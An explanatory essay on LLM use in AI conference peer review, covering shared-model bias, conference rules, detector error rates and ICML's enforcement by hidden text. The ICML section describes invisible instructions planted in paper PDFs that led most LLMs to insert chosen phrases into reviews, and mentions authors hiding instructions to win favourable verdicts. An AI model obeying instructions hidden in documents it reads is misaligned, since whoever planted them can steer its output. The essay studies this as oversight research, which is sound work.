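An "algorithmic monoculture" is a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can do harm even when the algorithm is good. In its model, two firms take turns to hire one candidate each, and each firm uses either its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared ranking. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two hires are better on average when both firms use their own.

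This happens because two separate rankings contain more information than one. If the shared ranking wrongly places a good candidate near the bottom, both firms overlook that person, while a firm with its own ranking might not. Similarly, in peer review, each hurried reviewer may write a better review with an LLM, but the area chair ends up with fewer independent opinions.

### Does one algorithm shut more people out?

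Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that being shut out everywhere by one algorithm is a wrong in itself, even if the people it excludes do not belong to a disadvantaged group. According to Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Creel later defended this position by arguing that people excluded everywhere could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer of them. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to make some of its choices at random.

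Hedden and Raghavan are not persuaded. They point out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without a job whether firms use one algorithm or many. The first firm's second choice may be the next firm's top choice, because the top candidate has already taken a job.

To apply this argument to conferences, suppose 100 papers are submitted to one conference, and rejected papers go on to a second and then a third. Each conference accepts 27% of what it receives, so the first takes 27 papers, the second takes 20 of the remaining 73, and the third takes 14 of the remaining 53. In total, 61 papers get in, however the conferences rank them. If all three use the same ranking, these are its top 61. An author with the penalty of 0.05 standard deviations would then have a 59.2% chance of acceptance, slightly better than the 58.4% from three independent decisions,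 because the penalty would count once instead of three times.

The earlier figure of 73% failing everywhere came from holding the cut-off fixed, as a conference would if it rejected every paper with an LLM score below 6. The figure would not apply to a conference that filled a set number of places from the LLM's ranking. Real conferences fall somewhere in between. They have rough targets for acceptance, but every round also brings new papers, so a resubmitted paper does not compete only with other rejected ones.

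The objection also doesn't settle which groups are excluded. Hedden and Raghavan accept that one algorithm with an extreme bias would exclude a whole group, where a mixture might not. They reply that a mixture can also exclude a group that no single algorithm ranks last, and that researchers can find and correct a bias more easily in one algorithm than in many. That last advantage requires access to the algorithm, and a conference can test its own official system but cannot inspect whatever its reviewers use in private.

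They also consider whether the same people would lose year after year. They argue that a sensible algorithm would change its ranking as candidates gained experience, while a mixture can keep rejecting the same person. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again, and B is rejected both times. The argument applies better to researchers' careers than to individual papers, because a rejected paper may be nearly unchanged three months later.

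Using many algorithms also puts poorer authors at a disadvantage. When firms judge independently, people who send more applications tend to get better results, and wealthier people can usually afford to send more. A large laboratory with time to revise and resubmit has the same advantage at conferences that judge independently. This advantage would be smaller if every conference gave the same verdict.

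Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates of varying ability, using estimates with random error. Firms made the best hires when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. They did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and worse when they all shared a single one. Averaging several LLMs' estimates could in principle help in a similar way, but LLMs' errors overlap more than people's do, so the gain would be smaller than in a simulation with independent errors.

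They are most concerned that a single algorithm will stop learning. If it underrates an unfamiliar kind of candidate, nobody hires such people, and no evidence appears to correct the mistake. In their simulation, users who always chose the option that looked best so far were more likely to overlook the better option when they all shared the same information than when separate groups learned independently. Conferences have some protection because authors can post a rejected paper online, where other researchers can read and cite it, though this helps the research more than it helps a student who needed the acceptance that year.

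Researchers also disagree about how much damage a monoculture could do overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss that can arise when firms freely choose between shared and private advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave in its model of hiring. Hedden and Raghavan cite a similar result, in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach on their own. These results concern the average quality of the people hired, so they don't rule out a system that selects nearly the best people overall but keeps rejecting the same few who deserved a place.

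### Noise, changing models and human bias

A small bias may seem unimportant because chance affects an author's record much more. In the worked example, the number of papers that an ordinary author gets accepted out of ten has a standard deviation of 1.4, while the penalty lowers the average by 0.16. No author could detect the penalty from their own record. A randomised comparison of single submissions would need about 11,400 papers in each of two groups to detect the gap reliably, and the groups combined would exceed the total number of submissions to ICLR 2026.

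But noise makes a bias harder to see without cancelling it, as the earlier example of a famous and an unknown laboratory showed. If LLMs make reviewing more consistent but keep the same preference, that preference will determine the outcome in more cases.

Models also differ and change quickly. If they preferred different authors, their biases could cancel out over a career. In the worked example, an author who received a penalty of 0.05 standard deviations at half of all conferences and an equal bonus at the other half would have an average acceptance chance of almost exactly 27%.

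Changing the model can weaken or strengthen a bias, but in the tests so far it has rarely reversed one. All nine models in *Justice in Judgment* preferred highly ranked universities, and all six LLMs in the experiment on writing style preferred confident papers, though the size of the preference varied.

Human reviewers may be more biased than LLMs, in which case using LLMs could reduce the total bias. Suppose human reviewers penalise a group by 0.10 standard deviations and an LLM penalises it by 0.05. Replacing the human reviewers with the LLM would raise the group's acceptance rate from 23.8% to 25.4%, even if every conference used the same LLM. Baumann and colleagues argue that LLMs share errors. They also argue that nobody can show that AI is less biased, because there is no agreed measure of a paper's true quality.

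An experiment that changes only the author's name on a paper measures bias even if no one knows how good the paper is. Until someone runs one on human and LLM reviewers side by side, we can only guess whether LLMs would make bias worse or better.

Double-blind review weakens the argument most for biases about affiliation and reputation, because these can't add up if reviewers don't know who the authors are. However, preprints can still reveal the authors, and many journals and funders show reviewers their names.

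Anonymity does not hide how a paper is written, but authors can change their prose more easily than their university, so a bias against their prose is less likely to follow them for a whole career. If authors learn that LLMs mark down words such as "may", they will probably use fewer of them. The penalty would then fall mainly on those who had not heard about it or who refused to overstate their results. Such a bias might harm the honesty of the literature more than it harms particular careers.

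### The years of data that nobody has

No study has followed the same authors through several conferences to see whether those who get lower scores from LLMs fall further behind. The trial by Kim and colleagues randomised the use of LLMs at one conference and ended when that conference made its decisions. Other studies of real reviews mostly infer from the text whether a reviewer used an LLM, and rarely identify which one. Without knowing the model, researchers cannot tell whether reviewers used the same one on an author's work twice.

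Following papers from one conference to the next is also difficult. Researchers who tried to trace the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 failed to find almost half of them. Separating LLM bias from human bias would also require data on how comparable authors fared when neither reviewers nor area chairs used LLMs, and that data is becoming hard to collect.

The remaining obstacle is the time such a study takes. The Dutch grant study needed eight years to show how far the narrow winners and losers had diverged. LLM-assisted reviews first became common in the ICLR 2024 cycle, so an eight-year study starting with those authors could not have results before 2032, when the models used to review their papers will be long out of use.

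## What rules have conferences set, and can they be enforced?

Most AI conferences let reviewers use LLMs to improve the wording of a review but not to judge the paper, and some now allow only tools that the conference supplies. Organisers have no reliable way to check whether reviewers follow these rules. ICML 2026 hid instructions to LLMs in its papers, caught 506 reviewers breaking a ban, and rejected 497 papers as a result, but many more reviewers had probably broken it. Software that detects LLM text flags more reviews, but some of those reviewers followed the rules. Across tens of thousands of reviews, even a small error rate means hundreds of false accusations.

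### Why conferences restrict LLMs

Submissions are unpublished, and a reviewer who pastes one into a commercial LLM may be giving it to a company. NeurIPS (2026) gives confidentiality as the first reason for its rule, and AAAI warns reviewers that LLMs may reveal part of a prompt to other users. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which says reviewers should not use a system unless they are confident that it complies with ACM's policies. The reviewer guide from FAccT (2026) forbids uploading any part of a submission to an outside website.

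Confidentiality is an argument against particular products more than against LLMs in general. ICML's permissive policy allows services that do not train on users' text and that limit how long they keep it, although the organisers admit that this definition of an acceptable service is an oversimplification. NeurIPS and CVPR instead provide LLMs through OpenReview, which keeps papers away from unapproved services. It remains uncertain whether LLM help improves reviews, and NeurIPS gives this as its second reason for caution.

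ICLR based its 2026 rules on accountability, requiring reviewers to disclose any LLM use and take responsibility for any falsehood the LLM produced. FAccT describes peer review as a dialogue between reviewers and authors, and considers an LLM-written review a breach of that understanding.

Conferences disagree most about whether authors must consent. ICML let authors opt out of having LLMs used on their papers, and the plan for NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* required consent from both reviewers and authors. CVPR banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025, but for 2027 everyone who submits a paper must agree to let the conference's approved LLM tools process it.

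Reviewers' heavy workloads are a reason to allow more LLM use. ICML said one of its aims was to "meet reviewers where they are", and many of the reviewers it surveyed beforehand said they depended on LLMs for writing.

| Venue | Kind of rule | What reviewers may do with an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, conservative policy | Ban | Nothing, apart from incidental use in tools such as web search |
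| NeurIPS 2026 | Ban with an exception | Use the conference's own LLM, on designated papers only |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Limited use | Ask questions about the paper and related work, and polish the review |
| CVPR 2027 | Limited use | Use approved tools, but not to assign scores or make decisions |
| ACL Rolling Review | Limited use | Paraphrase, check grammar and proofread |
| AAAI | Limited use | Improve the wording |
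| FAccT 2026 | Limited use | Check the language of their own review, or translate it |
| ICLR 2027 | Use with disclosure | Get help with writing, if they also hand in their own original text |

The same action can be acceptable at one conference and punishable at another. ICML's permissive policy allows a reviewer to upload a paper to an LLM service that does not train on it and ask about a lemma. FAccT forbids this, and CVPR lists uploading submissions to outside LLMs among the grounds for desk-rejecting the reviewer's own papers. ICML's permissive policy also lets reviewers ask an LLM to clarify a paper but not to summarise it, and the finished review would rarely show which they had done.

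### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML enforced its ban by hiding instructions in the papers, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explains. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, randomly picked two for each paper, and added text to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told an LLM to include both phrases in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading LLMs did so more than 80% of the time. When a review written under the ban contained the phrases, a person read it to make sure the reviewer was not simply reporting the hidden text. ICML used no general detectors of LLM-written text, and it acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs.

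Conferences punish authors who hide instructions in their papers, and ICLR treats this as attempted collusion. ICML's instruction was different because it was meant to produce two harmless phrases rather than a favourable verdict.

Agarwal and colleagues put the risk of even one false alarm among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. A rough calculation shows how the risk can be so low. The dictionary contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs of phrases. Suppose an honest review happens to contain eight of the phrases, an invented number. Those eight form 28 pairs, so the chance that one of them is the pair chosen for that paper is about 1 in 500 million. Over the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, the chance of any false alarm would be about 1 in 10,000. Because the organisers drew the phrases at random, an honest reviewer's style cannot make a match much more likely,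 whereas it can with a detector.

The search found 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those written under the ban, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all the reviews they had written. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were the reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers that depended on them, about 2% of all submissions. The penalties also hurt other authors, because area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews and some of the punished reviewers were likely to stop responding.

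The organisers expected to catch only careless reviewers who gave the paper to an LLM and copied its answer. In the post-conference survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, so most of those who broke the rule probably went undetected. The phrases also show only that an LLM supplied text. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, so a reviewer who worked out every criticism alone could receive the same penalty as one who had not read the paper.

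### Co-authors who broke no rule

ICML rejected papers because one author had broken its reviewing rules. One justification is that every submission uses other people's reviewing time, and the reciprocal reviewer reviews in return on behalf of all the authors. Removing offenders from the reviewer pool would hardly punish people who did not want to review. The risk of rejection also gives co-authors a reason to choose a conscientious reviewer.

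But the co-authors had little chance to prevent the violation. Reviews are confidential, so they could not supervise the reviewer's work. ICML also showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, so the co-authors did not know whether LLMs were forbidden unless the reviewer told them. Agarwal and colleagues report that people checked every case, but they do not mention any chance for authors to respond before the rejection. A student whose only submission was among the 497 lost the chance to publish in that round.

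NeurIPS takes a more gradual approach to careless reviewing in general. Soon after submission, it tells each paper's authors which of them are also reviewers. If one of them submits reviews late, they all lose access to the reviews of their paper until late in the rebuttal period. If a review is poor, the organisers notify the reviewer and ask for improvements, with desk rejection as a last resort. This works for late or thin reviews, which the reviewer can still fix, but it can't undo the upload of a paper to a forbidden service.

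ICLR's 2027 rules allow a harsher penalty than ICML's. The organisers may reject every paper co-authored by a reviewer who breaks the rules, which could be as many as 20. They may instead restrict the reviewer's future submissions, which seems fairer because it mainly affects the reviewer and gives co-authors time to make other plans.

### Why detectors are a weak basis for punishment

A detector can check every review, including those from conferences that did not mark their papers. But if it wrongly flags 1% of honest reviews, it will flag 500 out of 50,000 honest reviews. The share of flagged reviews that are honest depends on how many reviewers cheat. Suppose the detector also catches 96% of LLM-generated reviews. If reviewers submit 10,000 of these in addition to the 50,000 honest ones, it catches 9,600, and about 5% of all flagged reviews are honest. If they submit only 500, it catches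 480, and more than half of the flagged reviews are honest.

A 1% error rate is realistic. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha and colleagues ran five detectors on 50,156 reviews. They started with 3,499 human reviews written for conferences between 2013 and 2017, then had LLMs polish them, expand their main points or review the same papers from scratch. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors labelled reviews "AI", a label meant for fully generated text. The figures for the three kinds of LLM text come from the harder of the study's two test sets.

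| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| An LLM expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The second row matters most for conferences that allow polishing, because the reviewers it covers have followed the rules. Saha and colleagues point out that an error rate of 3% would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025, which had over 75,000 reviews. The risk also depends on which LLM did the polishing. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, an open model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 9.2% of the reviews polished by Qwen.

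A reviewer may also break a polishing-only rule by accident. LLMs sometimes added new criticisms when the researchers asked them only to improve grammar and clarity, especially if the prompt included the paper or set a high word limit. Reviewers who write in a second language are probably most at risk of being falsely accused, because they have the most reason to use the polishing and translation that the rules permit.

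The researchers tried to improve detection with information that conferences have. Giving the open detectors parts of the paper helped them find more generated reviews, but the best of them then flagged 9.5% of polished reviews, up from 4.6%. Comparing each review with 45 LLM reviews of the same paper falsely flagged at least 4% of polished reviews and 2% of purely human ones. A classifier trained on reviews did very well with LLMs it had seen in training, but with an LLM it had not seen, it wrongly flagged as many as 11.5% of polished reviews. Organisers cannot know in advance which LLMs reviewers will use.

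Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce a polishing-only rule. A complete ban is simpler to police because any LLM text breaks it, but the detector Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so most light use would go unnoticed. The study's estimates of how often detectors wrongly flag human reviews may be too low, since the detectors may have been trained on the old, public reviews used in the test. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that publicising the error rates could help reviewers who broke the rules claim innocence.

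Looking for violations by hand takes time away from reviewing. The programme chairs of FAccT (2026) reported that some reviewers and area chairs had to police suspected LLM use in manuscripts instead of engaging with the research. They called this "a difficult and unpleasant role" and asked their successors for a systematic policy. The area chair guide from FAccT (2025) told area chairs who suspected that an LLM had written a review to remind the reviewer of the rules.

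### How ICLR changed its approach

In November 2025, reviewers and authors began sharing apparently LLM-written reviews from ICLR 2026. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, one review complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the LLM had failed to read a figure. Pangram published its estimate of how many reviews were LLM-generated around the same time.

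ICLR responded by punishing bad content rather than LLM use itself. It used detectors only to decide which reviews area chairs should examine, and relied on the chairs to find false claims, misrepresentations or invented references. Authors who received such a review could confidentially send the evidence to the chairs. Reviewers responsible for very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected.

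This approach avoids most of the risk of false positives, because a polished but accurate review contains nothing to punish. It also misses some harmful reviews. An LLM can list true but trivial objections without inventing anything, and a chair would struggle to call that a violation. Authors had to do much of the work of proving a case in the same weeks they were writing their rebuttals.

For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use an LLM to write or edit any part of a review to disclose this and to submit the assessment they wrote themselves, along with their exchanges with the LLM. Senior area chairs and programme chairs can read this material, but authors cannot. The organisers would prefer reviewers to submit their unedited text as the review.

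The draft gives honest reviewers a defence, because if a detector flags a polished review, the chairs can check whether the criticisms were already in the original. The rule is weaker against dishonest reviewers. ICLR treats an LLM-written "original" as misrepresentation, but the chairs would again depend largely on detectors to prove it. Gusev's detector flagged well over half of ICLR reviews in 2027, more than the year before. Many of those reviewers may have followed the rule and disclosed their LLM use, but LLM text was still common under the requirement.

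### Proposed remedies for unfairness

Better enforcement would not make the LLMs fairer. Conferences and researchers have proposed other remedies, most of which lack a direct test.

| Remedy | Measured problem it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI reviews without scores | Undisclosed LLM use, and scores that change with the model version | AAAI pilot with no comparison group |
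| Hiding author details from the LLM | Higher scores for well-known authors and universities | Experiments with and without names, but none on web searches |
| Regular bias audits | Preferences for prestige and for confident wording | Researchers' tests of general models |
| Human decision-makers | Errors that LLMs share | No trial comparing decisions with and without AI reviews |
| Appeals | False criticisms and false accusations | No trial |
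| Fewer submissions | Overload, which reviewers give as a reason for using LLMs | Limits in force, but no trial |

For its 2027 conference, AAAI will continue to label its official LLM reviews and leave out scores. The label lets area chairs see which criticisms came from an LLM, and leaving out scores prevents a change of model from suddenly making the conference stricter. But the label doesn't cover reviewers' private use of LLMs.

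Removing author details works only if the LLM cannot recover them. According to AAAI, its system received only the anonymous paper, but its web searches could still have turned up a preprint with the authors' names. A conference could easily test this by reviewing the same papers with search on and off and checking how often the system identified the authors. Removing author details would not stop an LLM from favoring confident prose, if it has that preference.

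A bias audit would give a conference's own system pairs of papers that differ in only one respect, such as the author's university or the number of hedges. Given how much LLMs' repeated scores varied in the experiment on writing style, an audit would need between about 400 and 2,400 papers, each reviewed twice, to reliably detect a bias of 0.1 points. At AAAI's cost of less than $1 per review, the audit would cost under $5,000. The organisers would have to repeat it whenever they changed the model, and ask the system for scores even if the published reviews had none.

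ICML similarly planned to compare the scores given under its two LLM policies during reviewing and to compensate for any systematic difference. That check concerned only average scores.

Several conferences promise that people will make the decisions. CVPR does not allow LLMs to score papers or decide which to accept. AAAI also leaves decisions to humans, but it gives senior committee members LLM summaries of the reviewers' discussions. LLM output can still influence decisions made by people, and nearly half of the area chairs in ICML's survey had used LLMs. The NeurIPS experiment will show how area chairs rate reviews written with different kinds of LLM help, but a conference would have to withhold AI reviews from a random sample of papers to learn whether those reviews change decisions.

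Appeals would help authors whom an LLM had wrongly criticised, but conferences offer few. FAccT (2026) allows no appeals against decisions for its 2027 conference, desk rejections at CVPR are final, and AAAI authors rejected in the first phase cannot reply to the AI review. Organisers have a practical reason to limit appeals. ICLR rejected about 8,400 papers after full review in 2026, and appeals against a tenth of those decisions would have meant reconsidering 840 papers.

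New reviewers would also overturn many sound decisions by chance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a second committee would have accepted roughly 15% of the papers that the first rejected. Limiting appeals to errors that a third person can check, such as a misread equation or a mistaken accusation of LLM use, would avoid many of these reversals.

FAccT has tried letting authors answer criticism by revising their papers. In 2026, its area chairs asked for revisions of 304 papers, gave authors three and a half weeks, and then had the same reviewers look again. FAccT accepted 216 (71%), but there was no comparison group, so it's unclear how many would have been accepted without revision. FAccT reviewed 933 papers in all, so the method might not work for a conference with 20,000.

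Reducing submissions would address the overload behind much LLM use. AAAI now caps each author at 10 papers, half of ICLR's limit, but few authors submit enough papers for such caps to matter. ICLR's tighter limit on papers without a qualified reviewer did not stop submissions from growing sharply in 2027, although the total might have been higher without it. Even at FAccT, a smaller conference that received 985 submissions in 2026, the chairs could not recruit as many reviewers as they wanted.
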